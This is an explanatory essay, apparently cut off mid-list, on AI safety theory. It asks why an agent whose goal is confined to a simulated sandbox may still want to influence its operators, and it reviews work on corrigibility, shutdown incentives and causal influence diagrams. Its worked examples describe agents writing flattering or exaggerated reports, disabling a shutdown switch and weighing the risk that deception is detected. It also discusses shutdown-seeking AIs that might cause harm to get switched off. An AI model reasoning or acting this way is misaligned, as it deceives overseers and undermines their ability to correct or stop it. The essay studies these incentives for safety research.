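# Why an agent whose goal is confined to a sandbox may still care what its operators do

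## What is a sandboxed goal, and what can operators do to a sandbox?

A sandboxed goal is one that scores an AI agent only on what happens inside a restricted domain, called the sandbox. The sandbox is usually a simulation or a virtual machine (a computer that exists only as software on another computer). For example, an agent might be scored on how many simulated tomatoes it grows in a simulated greenhouse, and real tomatoes would not count. People who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, became interested in such goals because an agent with no stake in the outside world might have no reason to resist the people who run it. The sandbox's operators are those people and any systems acting for them.

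"Agent" has a narrow meaning in most of these arguments: something that maximises expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function $U$, which gives every possible outcome a number, and it has beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action. It weights each number by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

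Suppose one planting plan yields 100 kg of simulated tomatoes for certain, while another yields 160 kg with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The second plan has an expected yield of 112 kg, so an agent whose utility is kilograms of tomatoes picks it. The agent doesn't need an inner life to make this choice. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that anyone who dislikes saying that machines "know" and "want" things can take it to mean that they act as if they do.

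An outcome consists of $s$, everything that happens in the sandbox during a run, and $w$, everything else in the world. A goal is sandboxed if its score $U$ depends only on $s$, so that $U(s, w) = U(s)$. Two worlds with identical simulated greenhouses get the same score, even if the building next door has burned down in one of them.

A sandboxed goal restricts what counts toward the agent's goal, which is easy to confuse with restricting what the agent can do. Security engineers mostly use "sandbox" for a locked environment that a program can't get out of. But an agent in a locked environment can have a goal about the whole world, and the greenhouse agent, whose goal is sandboxed, could in principle have an open internet connection. The hope is that locking the environment matters much less once the goal is right.

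### Reset, edit, shutdown

A run is one stretch of activity in the sandbox, from its start to its planned end or an earlier shutdown. Operators can intervene in a run in three ways, all familiar from video games.

A reset returns the sandbox to an earlier state, like reloading a saved game. In the greenhouse, the operators might go back from day 60 to day 10 because a bug had let plants grow without water. An edit changes the state or the rules while the run continues. The operators might halve the water supply or delete a row of plants. A shutdown ends the run. If the season was supposed to last 100 days and the operators close the program on day 60, the plants that would have ripened in the last 40 days never do.

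Operators need no hostile motive for any of this. They may have found a mistake, or need the hardware for something else.

### Why an agent would resist correction

Researchers worry about shutdown because being stopped usually lowers an ordinary expected-utility maximiser's score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the standard illustration, which Thornley quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

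In a hypothetical example, a robot's utility is the number of coffees it delivers today. It will deliver 100 if left alone, but there is a 30% chance that its owners switch it off before the first delivery, so its expected utility is 70. It could instead spend part of the morning disabling the switch. That would leave time for only 95 deliveries but cut the chance of shutdown to 5%, raising its expected utility to $0.95 \times 95 = 90.25$. So it disables the switch, although its utility function has no term for switches, owners or survival.

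The robot's reason here is an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to bring something about because it serves the goal, even though the goal places no value on the thing itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) extends the point from shutdown to changes of goal. If an agent maximises $U$ and its programmers want to switch it to $U^*$, the agent will rate the switch by $U$, and the switch will look bad because afterwards nobody will be working on $U$. An agent that understands the programmers meant $U^*$ all along still has this incentive, and it also knows which change it has to prevent. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent that goal from being changed, even if the agent places no value on the stability of its goals as such.

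This reasoning undermines corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they set at least four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. Thornley uses a narrower notion, "shutdownable", which requires only that the agent shut down when people want it to.

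Incentives of this kind affect an agent's behaviour only if it knows enough to act on them. Thornley's example of a safe system is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. We can be fairly confident that MuZero doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did, so any preferences it might have about shutdown make no difference. According to a passage quoted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post, this changes when an agent understands that it is an AI running on a computer, among programmers whose behaviour it can model. MuZero is safe because it lacks both this knowledge and the ability to resist, and we can't count on either limitation lasting as systems improve.

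Designers could also subtract points for deception or for blocking the off switch. Soares and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the agent would still gain from influencing its programmers and so would look for ways to do it that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They would rather not build a system that runs this search, even if they expect the search to fail. They want an agent with no incentive to influence its programmers, but in 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all their conditions.

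### The hope: an AI that cares only about an abstract room

A sandboxed goal looks like a direct way to get such an agent. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility* who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described one version of the idea in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* His index of his own proposals, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, dates it to 24 August 2015.

Armstrong asks the reader to imagine an extremely detailed model of a sealed room. The room holds a simulated human with advanced cancer, a month's supply of food, drink and air, and medical equipment: programmable surgical tools, apparatus for mixing chemicals, and a loudspeaker. The AI sends commands into the room through defined channels, and its preferences concern only what happens there. It scores well if the human ends up "alive and not having cancer", which the operators define as well as they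 can.

Armstrong expects the AI's first attempts to kill the patient, through some hole in the definition that nobody had noticed. The operators then tighten the definition, perhaps add some tools, and run the AI again. After a few rounds it finds something that they would also call a cure. They study how it worked, try it on simulated patients with other cancers, and adapt it for real patients, all without the AI needing a goal that involves real medicine.

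Armstrong contrasts this with the usual AI box, where engineers try to isolate a physical machine from its surroundings. His box is abstract, so for the purposes of the goal there are no surroundings. Unlike the case for MuZero, the strongest form of the argument doesn't rely on the AI's ignorance. The AI may be far more intelligent than its operators, know precisely what computer it is running on, and have some way of reaching the outside world. It could acquire money, copies of itself, or the operators' trust, but all of these belong to $w$. As long as they leave $s$ unchanged, $U(s)$ stays the same, and the effort of getting them is wasted. Lying to the operators would be pointless for the same reason. Armstrong therefore thinks the AI would have no motive to hide tricks in its output that could trap or seduce its readers.

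Armstrong applies the same reasoning to a subtler danger, that the AI might build a second general intelligence inside the room. If the goal penalised that, the AI would have a reason to find a loophole in the definition of "general intelligence". He suggests leaving the penalty out of the goal and asking the AI whether the room contains a general intelligence. If its goal doesn't depend on the answer, the AI has no reason to get around the question. If the answer is yes, the operators change the room until the answer is no.

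Armstrong acknowledged that a room this accurate would need at least whole-brain emulation, a working simulation of a particular human brain, and he called the problem of working with worse models unsolved. Problems closer to pure mathematics are easier, because people can already write down the whole model. He warned that many rounds of testing and changing amount to a search for whatever wins human approval, which isn't a safe thing to search for. He also warned against treating good behaviour in the room as evidence that the AI could safely be released into the real world. The scheme also requires the AI to have no preferences about anything outside the room, including later versions of itself working on the same problem. He suggested ways to ensure this, from resetting the AI to "rigorous programming of the problem definition", but didn't work any of them out in the post.

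Armstrong's later post, *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* (March 2016), gives what is probably the best argument for the approach. Most ideas about containing an AI rest on simplified models of the world, which are always somewhat wrong. Inside a model, though, the model is exactly true, because what a given program does from a given starting point with given inputs is a mathematical fact that nobody can change. But Armstrong also notes that a virtual machine is a model that people *try* to implement exactly on real hardware. People can therefore interfere with the sandbox that a physical computer is running, even though they can't change the mathematical one.

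In Armstrong's description, the operators routinely intervene in the sandbox. They modify the environment however they like and rerun the experiment, and in one variant they stop it if anything starts to look dangerous. He counts this control among the proposal's main strengths. Commenters on his post saw a problem with it, and some of his later designs have the AI stop itself. A diagram of what influences what helps to explain the issue.

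### How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram consists of nodes and arrows. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly causes the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, and part of it looks like this:

Gas knob → Gas level → Flame → Meat cooked

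Three more nodes feed into these. Whether the gas is connected affects the gas level, the igniter affects the flame, and whether anyone has put the meat on affects whether it cooks. A node's ancestors are all the nodes that lead to it when you follow the arrows from tail to head. The knob is an ancestor of "Meat cooked" even though it never touches the meat. A diner who cares only about how the meat turns out has a goal about that one node, which has six ancestors.

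Diagrams like this also show what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat is coming out well done. Someone now overrides the burner and forces the flame to low, for example by burning a little kerosene in the grill. To work out the result, erase the arrows into "Flame", write in the new value, and follow the arrows forward. The meat comes out rare. The gas level stays high, because it lies upstream of the change. The usual notation for this operation is do(Flame = low). (The causal literature calls it an "intervention", which has nothing specially to do with operators.)

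Setting a variable is different from observing it. Two events are correlated when the probability of both together differs from the product of their separate probabilities, and then each is evidence about the other. That can happen without either causing the other. Say it storms on 20% of days, and a barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and on 10% of the rest. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at about 69%:

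$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

Air pressure affects both the barometer needle and the weather, but when someone pushes the needle down with a finger, its position no longer depends on the pressure. That person should leave their probability of a storm at 20%, which we write as $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.2$.

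In a sandbox, one thing can also be evidence of another without causing it. If the simulated calendar in the greenhouse reads day 90, that is strong evidence that nobody shut the run down on day 60. But setting the calendar forward to day 90 would not stop the operators from shutting the run down.

The operators may be among the causes of a sandboxed goal's score. When the AI answers the question about a second intelligence in Armstrong's room, the operators read the answer and decide from it whether to change the room. The simplest diagram of the room omits this step. It has three nodes in a row: the AI's commands, the state of the room, and the score. The hope for a sandboxed goal looks sound in that diagram because the outside world doesn't appear in it.

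## Why would a goal confined to the sandbox give reasons to act on its operators?

Putting the operators into the diagram gives the agent a second route to its score:

Agent's action → What the operators see → Operators' decision → State of the sandbox → Score

An agent's actions can affect the state of the sandbox in two ways. Ordinary work changes it directly. The agent's actions can also change it indirectly, by affecting what the operators see on a screen or read in a report and then whether they decide to reset, edit or shut down. The goal places no value on the operators' decision itself, but that decision affects how well the goal is met, so the agent can have an instrumental incentive to influence it.

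In the comments on Armstrong's *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, one reader objected that the AI might work out that its patients have cancer because people outside the room keep giving it to them, and conclude that the only real cure is to take over the outside world and stop them. The reply was that designers should define the AI's motivation entirely in terms of the model and reset it between episodes. According to the next comment, this doesn't help, because as long as reality has a causal influence on the model, "the AI's motivation includes reality". The comment's example is an AI whose only goal is to win an online shooting game, though most of the useful actions are outside the game. It could trace its opponents' internet addresses, find out who they are, break into secure systems, and rattle them over the game's chat with embarrassing facts about their childhoods. It might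 even send armed police to their homes.

Another commenter put the point more generally in the discussion of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The commenter compared a goal limited in space with a goal limited in time. Someone who ultimately cared only about what happens a year from now would still try to shape the months in between, because those months affect what happens then. In the same way, an agent whose goal covers only the inside of a simulation has reason to shape anything outside that affects the simulation. (The commenter set shutdown aside, since it isn't obvious how such a goal should score a run that stops early.)

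When operators can intervene, what happens in the sandbox, $s$, depends partly on the rest of the world, $w$, so the agent can raise $U(s)$ by changing $w$. Money, copies and trust may therefore be useful to the agent, contrary to the hope that they would be useless because they leave $s$ unchanged.

### A factory with a 40% chance of a reset

Suppose an agent runs a simulated factory, and its score is the number of widgets there at the end of the run. If the operators leave it alone, it will finish with 80. They follow its progress through the reports it writes, and there is a 40% chance that they see something they don't like and reset the factory to a state they saved earlier. The agent then has less time left and finishes with 30. Its expected score is

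$$0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 30 = 60.$$

The agent could instead write flattering reports, which play down the jams and dwell on whatever is going well. Writing them costs 5 widgets of production, whether or not a reset follows, but cuts the chance of a reset to 10%:

$$0.9 \times 75 + 0.1 \times 25 = 70.$$

So it writes the flattering reports. In general, if $p$ is the chance of an intervention without the influence, $p'$ the chance with it, and $c$ the cost, then influence pays when

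$$(p - p') \times (\text{score if left alone} - \text{score if reset}) > c.$$

Here the left side is $0.3 \times 50 = 15$ widgets, so flattery would still be worthwhile if the agent had to give up 14 widgets for it. It would not be worthwhile if resets did so little damage that the factory still finished with 70 widgets after one. The gap would then be 10 and the benefit 3, which is less than the 5 widgets the agent gives up for the reports.

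The gap can also be negative. Suppose the agent has let a fault build up, and a reset would raise the final count from 80 to 95. The agent now gains by making a reset *more* likely, and exaggerating reports of trouble might be the easiest way to do that. An agent with this goal gains from whichever decision leads to more widgets, so it isn't generally opposed to intervention.

Forecasts can be valuable too, even if the agent has no influence at all. Suppose it writes no reports and nothing it does changes the 40%. It could still choose a second plan and run the machines hard at the start, before the operators save the state they would go back to. The machines would wear out sooner, so the total would be lower if nobody intervened, but more widgets would survive a reset.

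| Plan | Left alone | After a reset | Expected at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Front-loaded | 65 | 50 | 59 |

With no further information, the agent picks the steady plan because its expected score is one widget higher. If the agent knew in advance whether a reset was coming, it would use the steady plan when there was no reset and the front-loaded plan when there was one, for an expected score of $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 50 = 68$. A perfect forecast therefore raises the expected score by 8 widgets, which is called its value of information. A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a reset is coming, is worth 4.6 widgets.

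The two plans are so close that a small change can alter which one is better, and front-loading becomes the better plan once the chance of a reset passes about 43%. An agent whose goal counts only simulated widgets can therefore benefit from knowing facts about real people, such as how closely they have been watching or whether another team wants the hardware.

### Telling control from information

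*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for both kinds of incentive in a diagram that has no numbers attached. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility (here, the score). The results cover diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation.

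Suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects one variable, $X$, without changing how the decision affects anything else. By their definition, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if that choice would matter to its expected score. In the factory, the agent's best option is to send flattering reports, which gives an expected score of 70. Now suppose it sends the same reports, but the operators respond as if they had read plain ones. The agent still loses the 5 widgets, but the chance of a reset goes back to 40%, and the expected score falls to $0.6 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 25 = 55$. Because the score changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the operators' decision. An earlier paper in this line of work, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), notes that such an agent can equally be said to lose utility when it loses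 the ability to control $X$, and here it would lose 15 widgets.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and on to the score. Both what the operators see and what they decide meet this condition. The condition doesn't depend on whether $X$ is inside the sandbox, so confining the goal can't remove the incentive unless it also removes an arrow.

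"Admits" means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, though the real numbers may not. If there is no path, no numbers can produce it, so the test is more useful for ruling incentives out than for establishing them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't compare the strengths of different incentives, and that somebody has to know the causal relationships first.

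Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and whose objective is clicks. The posts can influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions even though they are not part of its objective. For instance, more emotional users might be easier to predict, which would favour posts that stir up strong feelings. They give the same reading of Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI would manipulate its human overseer: the AI would have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

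This incentive is easy to confuse with the value of control and with side effects. The value of control is what the agent would gain if it could set a variable at will. An earlier version of the framework, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), quotes a definition of it as the most that a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. For a factory agent that can't influence its operators, control over resets is worth 20 widgets, because preventing them would raise its expected score from 60 to 80. But none of the agent's own actions affect resets, so this value gives it no reason to do anything. If the agent's heavy computing makes the fans roar and irritates the operators, that is a side effect. The agent has no incentive to irritate or soothe them unless their irritation affects its score.

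Value of information needs a separate test, which applies only to variables that the agent's decision doesn't affect, because an agent can't observe something before acting if it depends on how the agent acts. The test adds an arrow from $X$ to the decision, so that the agent sees $X$ first. The diagram admits value of information for $X$ if $X$ can still provide evidence about the score once the agent's action and everything else it observes are known. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts the grades of new students. In their hypothetical cohort, it is worth knowing an applicant's high school, which affects the quality of their education, but not their gender, which has no effect on performance.

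In the factory without reports, the operators' decision affects the score but the agent can't affect the decision, so information about the decision is valuable to the agent but it has no incentive to control it. When the reports are restored, the agent's action can affect the decision, so the information test no longer applies to the decision directly. It applies instead to the facts behind the decision, such as how strict the operators are. The agent can't change their strictness, but knowing it would help the agent choose a production plan and work out which reports would reassure them. An agent that learns to predict its operators often learns what it would need to influence them.

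### What the argument assumes

The argument that the agent gains by influencing its operators has five premises:

1. An intervention would change the score.
2. The goal scores the run that actually happens, including whatever the operators do to it.
3. The agent's actions affect what the operators see, and through that what they decide.
4. The agent has a model of the world that includes this chain.
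5. The options it compares when choosing what to do include actions that work through the operators.

Suppose first that interventions make no difference to the score, so that the factory finishes with 80 widgets with or without a reset. The gap is then zero, and the agent has no reason to give up anything to influence its operators. If the same is true of every available plan, the agent also gains nothing from forecasting interventions. Interventions are unlikely to leave the score unchanged by accident, because operators reset, edit and shut things down to change what happens next. Designers would have to arrange the scoring so that the changes cancel out.

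The argument also fails if the goal scores something other than the actual run. An agent that cares only about an abstract game of Go, for example, might lose nothing when somebody unplugs the computer. A goal could also exclude interrupted runs from the score. In either case, any remaining incentive depends on the details of the scoring rule.

Even if the agent can't influence the operators, the perfect forecast is still worth 8 widgets. But a useful sandbox almost inevitably gives the agent some way to influence them. Armstrong's operators run the room to study the cures it produces, and anything they study can affect their decisions. They could prevent this by intervening on a fixed timetable or at random, regardless of what they see. But then they couldn't stop a run in response to it going wrong, which is much of the point of having operators.

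An agent that has no information about its operators can't plan around them, which is part of why MuZero is safe. This protection is weaker than it looks if the agent learns by trial and error. Suppose training rewards whatever led to a high widget count over thousands of runs, and operators reset the agent less often when its reports were cheerful. The agent could then learn to write cheerful reports even if it has no information about why they help.

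Finally, the agent might never consider such actions. One defender of Armstrong's proposal argued in the comments that the AI would be purely a planner. It would search for commands that work in a fixed model of the room supplied by its designers, much as it might search for the factors of a large number. It wouldn't consider manipulating the operators, because the model doesn't include them. Critics in the thread answered that an AI which can't update an inaccurate model isn't a very good AI, and that one which does learn might come to represent more than the room. The defender pointed to existing planning algorithms that work from a fixed model, but conceded that building a capable AI that never tries to infer its own model of the world is a separate problem. That seems like the right conclusion, because the objection doesn't apply to an agent that reliably plans without a realistic picture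 of its own situation.

### A general version of the argument

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the reasoning well beyond sandboxes. Clark considers any settled goal that takes time to achieve and doesn't itself require humans to exist and do well. A count of simulated widgets easily qualifies. People who can override the agent at any moment then reduce how much of the goal it can expect to achieve, by

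$$d = vL,$$

where $v$ is the chance that they intervene and $L$ is the expected loss if they do. In the factory, $d = 0.4 \times 50 = 20$ widgets, which is the difference between the 80 that the agent would make undisturbed and the 60 that it expects.

Clark doesn't conclude that the agent will fight its overseers. It can accept the discount, make itself indispensable, try to influence them, or try to remove their power to intervene, and it will compare the prices. For influence, the net gain over simply complying (leaving aside any harm that the campaign does to the resources people supply) is

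$$R = q\Delta - c - p(d' - d).$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the attempt works, $\Delta$ is how much of the discount it recovers, $c$ is how many widgets the agent gives up to make it, $p$ is now the chance that it provokes an intervention, and $d'$ is the loss in that case. The flattering reports had $q = 1$, $\Delta = 15$, $c = 5$ and $p = 0$, for a gain of 10. Suppose instead that the operators have a 20% chance of detecting the flattery and responding with a drastic reset that loses 70 widgets. The gain becomes $0.8 \times 15 - 5 - 0.2 \times (70 - 20) = -3$, so plain reports are better. With these numbers, flattery stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes about 15%. Operators who check reports and respond firmly can therefore remove the agent's reason to influence them, although the agent also gains from anything that makes them check less.

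The agent can also reassure its operators by doing good work. Clark draws a chain much like the one at the start of this section, with separate nodes for the agent's conduct, what the overseers observe and what they decide. Clark points out that the graphical test for a control incentive gives the same result for honest and manipulative influence. Suppose that properly fixing the jams in the factory would reduce output by 5 widgets and cut the chance of a reset to 10%. The expected score is 70, the same as with flattery, so a goal defined by the number of widgets gives no reason to prefer the repair. To distinguish honest influence from manipulation, Clark asks whether the agent would still gain from controlling what the overseers observe if its actual conduct no longer affected their observations. If so, it benefits from deceiving them. If it would do equally well with accurate observations,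 it is relying on earned trust. The diagram alone doesn't show whether the agent can deceive the overseers, or whether it would gain more than it lost by doing so.

Clark also tested whether current AI models can work out the argument, which bears on whether a capable agent's model of the world would include it. Eight models from different developers were given the bare premises (a settled goal, a need to keep running, people who can override) and asked what follows. In a pilot with one answer per model, all eight inferred that a possible override lowers the expected achievement of the goal, but only five inferred a reason to make an override less likely. The other three objected that the prompt had called the override "outside A's control", and an agent has no reason to try to change something it can't affect. Clark then rewrote the prompt so that the overseers' power to intervene was fixed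 but their inclination to use it could change. Of 79 answers to the new version, 76 inferred the lower expected achievement and 60 inferred the reason to make an override less likely. Six of the eight models gave the full argument in most of their answers.

This is fairly good evidence that current models can follow the reasoning when given the premises, but not that they would come up with the premises unprompted or act on the conclusion. Clark likewise says it doesn't show what deployed systems want. A single AI model scored all the answers. The paper went through 45 rounds of review by AI models, which Clark states is not peer review.

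Clark admits other limits. With all its conditions attached, the central claim is "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. It applies to agents that maximise, or nearly do, and an agent that stops at "good enough" may never consider the chance of an override. The agent must also model people competently, pursue its goal for long enough that an interruption matters, and expect nothing useful from being overruled. An agent that trusts its overseers to catch its mistakes, like the factory agent with the hidden fault, can have a *negative* discount and would then value their oversight.

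The argument also establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. Hardware failures reduce expected scores too, and human intervention may not be the larger risk. If the operators are happy with the factory and the chance of a reset is only 5%, then even reports that removed that chance entirely would save an average of 2.5 widgets. Writing them would mean making 5 fewer widgets, so the agent wouldn't do it.

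## What is an interrupted run worth to the agent?

The factory agent's score was the number of widgets in the factory at the end of the run, so a reset wiped out everything the agent had made since the operators saved the state. The designers could instead count every widget the agent ever makes, including those that a reset later erases. An undisturbed run still scores 80. If the agent makes 40 widgets before a reset and 30 after it, the interrupted run now scores 70.

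The operators' reset hasn't changed, but the agent now loses 10 widgets to it instead of 50. Cutting the chance of a reset from 40% to 10% therefore saves an expected $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ widgets, fewer than the 5 the agent gives up by writing flattering reports. The agent's expected score is 76 with plain reports and 74 with flattering ones, so it writes plain reports.

Counting this way can also make the agent gain from resets. If each reset restores the raw materials that the agent has used up, an interrupted run might produce 100 widgets in total, more than an uninterrupted run would.

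Edits can be attractive under either convention. Suppose the operators are considering an edit that adds a machine and raises the final count from 80 to 95. There is a 10% chance that they make it. By spending 2 widgets' worth of effort on making the factory look overstretched, the agent can raise that chance to 50%. Its expected score goes from

$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 95 = 81.5 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.5 \times 78 + 0.5 \times 93 = 85.5,$$

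so it invites the intervention.

Shutdown forces the designers to make a choice, because a run that stops on day 60 has no count for day 100. Suppose the machines wear out, so that the agent makes 60 widgets in the first 60 days and would make only 20 in the last 40. There are at least three ways to score a run that the operators stop on day 60:

| Scoring rule for a run stopped on day 60 | Score | Benefit of cutting the chance of shutdown from 40% to 10% |
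|---|---|---|
| Unfinished runs score nothing | 0 | +24 |
| Widgets made so far | 60 | +6 |
| Average daily output, scaled up to 100 days | 100 | −6 |

Under the first rule, the agent would make some effort to keep the operators from stopping the run. Under the last, it would want them to stop it on day 60, before the worn machines lower its average. A designer could pick any of these rules without thinking about the operators.

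### Too low and too high

Soares and colleagues turned this observation into two theorems. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and then the agent acts again. If the programmers don't press the button, the agent gets its normal utility, measured here in widgets. If they do, the agent gets a fixed utility $h$ for shutting down and less for anything else, so it always obeys the button.

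A utility function on its own has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every score changes none of the agent's choices. But once the designers combine a function for normal work with one for shutdown, the level of $h$ matters a great deal.

Suppose an action lowers the agent's normal utility but makes the programmers less likely to press the button, such as deceiving them. By Theorem 1, the agent prefers this action to behaving normally if $h$ is low enough. Theorem 2 covers actions that lower normal utility but make a press more likely, which the agent prefers if $h$ is high enough.

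Both levels follow from one inequality. Let $v$ be the score of an undisturbed run, $c$ the cost of the influence, and $p$ and $p'$ the chances of a press without and with it. The influence pays when

$$(p - p')(v - h) > (1 - p')\,c.$$

This is the factory inequality from before, except that a shutdown is now worth the same $h$ to the agent however many widgets it has given up. Giving up widgets therefore lowers the agent's payoff only if the run continues, which has probability $1 - p'$.

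Let $v = 80$ and the initial chance of a press be 40%. If reports use up 5 widgets and cut that chance to 10%, the agent gains from them whenever $h$ is below 65. If sabotage uses up 5 widgets and raises the chance to 70%, the agent gains from it whenever $h$ is above 85. Between 65 and 85, the agent does neither. If reports and sabotage each use up only half a widget, that range shrinks to between 78.5 and 80.5.

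Only a value of exactly 80 stays safe however easy influence becomes. Soares and colleagues use the same equalising constant in their simple model, where they set $h$ to the most utility that the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Both branches are then worth the same, so the agent has no reason to steer towards either. They note that a value near the constant may be good enough if manipulation is difficult, but that it has to be closer as manipulation gets easier.

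The designers have to know the constant in advance, but the right value changes with the agent's circumstances. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now do far more with its time than the shutdown compensation is worth, so it has a reason to protect itself. An agent that suffers a serious loss has a reason to get its shutdown button pressed. In the factory, compensation of 80 is too low if the agent discovers on day 30 that it can make 120 widgets, and too high if half the machines break and it can make only 40. Soares and colleagues therefore go on to consider compensation that adjusts to the agent's action.

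The difficulty also arises for agents that don't maximise expected utility. Thornley proved three more general theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop it being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Roughly, an agent that prefers either outcome, pressed or unpressed, will act to bring it about, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Under the third theorem, patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. Patience helps make an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off between usefulness and keeping the agent from influencing the button.

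### Goals of being shut down

Soares and colleagues think it is dangerous for an agent to value shutdown very highly, because an agent that couldn't press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, nevertheless propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down.

To get useful work from an AI whose goal is to be shut down, people would block its shutdown until it completed tasks. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe in exchange for work. An AI that couldn't hack the lock would do the work, but if it learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, which would warn people that it had gained a dangerous ability.

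Goldstein and Robinson give several answers to the worry that a shutdown-seeking AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. If it did, they argue, the result would be just a shutdown, and its developers could start again with another AI. They accept that this makes the AI less useful, but say developers could use shutdown-seeking systems only to test their methods, and then deploy systems with ordinary goals. They also suggest giving the AI two shutdown buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that it seeks and one for a "sad" shutdown that it avoids. Operators could threaten a misbehaving AI with the sad one.

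Commenters on their draft were more worried about what the AI might do before the shutdown. One argued that, for a hard task, it would be much easier to fail catastrophically, so that people shut the AI down, than to succeed. The AI might also do real damage instead of only threatening it, since that might get a faster response.

Another comment compared an AI that wants staples with one that wants to be shut down. If the first threatens to blow up a building unless someone funds a staple factory, it runs a risk, because people may respond by shutting it down. The same response to a threat from the second would give it what it wants. One reader replied that people should commit to giving in to any plausible threat at once. The reader conceded that this would destroy the AI's immediate usefulness, but expected it to lead over time to AIs whose goals better match what people want.

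The critics seem to have the better case in this exchange. The first answer from Goldstein and Robinson covers harmless trickery but not harm done as a means of getting shut down. The sad button addresses such harm but brings back the problem the proposal was meant to avoid, because the agent now has a reason to keep its operators from pressing that button, for example by hiding its misbehaviour.

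Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to remove the AI's need to provoke people. In this version, shutdown is the AI's primary goal, and it pursues an ordinary task only if it can't achieve that. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, in the security engineer's sense of locked environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, just strong enough that people ought to worry if the AI got out. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the two.

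The AI should be able to use each dangerous ability to reach that button quickly. If people are worried about the AI getting unrestricted web access, they can set up a website that triggers a shutdown as soon as the AI visits it, and tell the AI the address. If they are worried about its skill at reading people, they can open the inner sandbox to anyone who solves puzzles about what others believe and want. The puzzles need to be easier than manipulating the real operators.

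Conitzer uses this to answer the worry that the AI will manipulate people through its text interface. If it can manipulate them and still can't get out, the inner sandbox was too strong, and its builders should have provided an exit that used the same ability. The website might be enough, since an AI that can manipulate people can presumably get one of them to visit a web page. Conitzer admits that designers may get some of these judgments wrong.

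Conitzer also sketches a proof that people following the scheme would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People will test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

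The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and the exercise is useful because it shows how much has to go right. The fourth assumption looks especially fragile, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer counts this among the main concerns.

Whether the agent cares what its operators do depends on whether it needs them to reach its goal. An agent with its own working button can ignore them. But both proposals include a version in which people promise to shut the AI down once it has done a good enough job. Its score then depends on whether those people believe the job was good enough, so it has much the same reason to write flattering reports as the factory agent.

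An agent's interest in its operators could extend beyond the shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences against people permanently disabling it while it was off. They also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to remove its goal, since without that goal it is less likely to shut down.

### Does a Go program care about this game?

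All of this tuning would be unnecessary if the goal weren't about the actual run. One defender of this idea said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, doesn't care if someone unplugs it halfway through a game (unless its training somehow included that), because it cares about the abstract game of Go rather than the game on this particular computer. On this view, whether a computer keeps running a simulation is a fact about our world, not the simulated one, and assuming that the program minds being unplugged treats it too much like a person.

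A critic replied by asking whether a highly capable Go program would care if its programmers intervened in the middle of a game to give the other side an advantage.

The answer depends on what exactly the goal scores, and "the abstract game of Go" could mean at least three things. Suppose the programmers remove two of the program's stones:

- If the goal scores wins in the games that actually take place, the program has lost something. It has a reason to stop the programmers, so this wasn't really an abstract goal.
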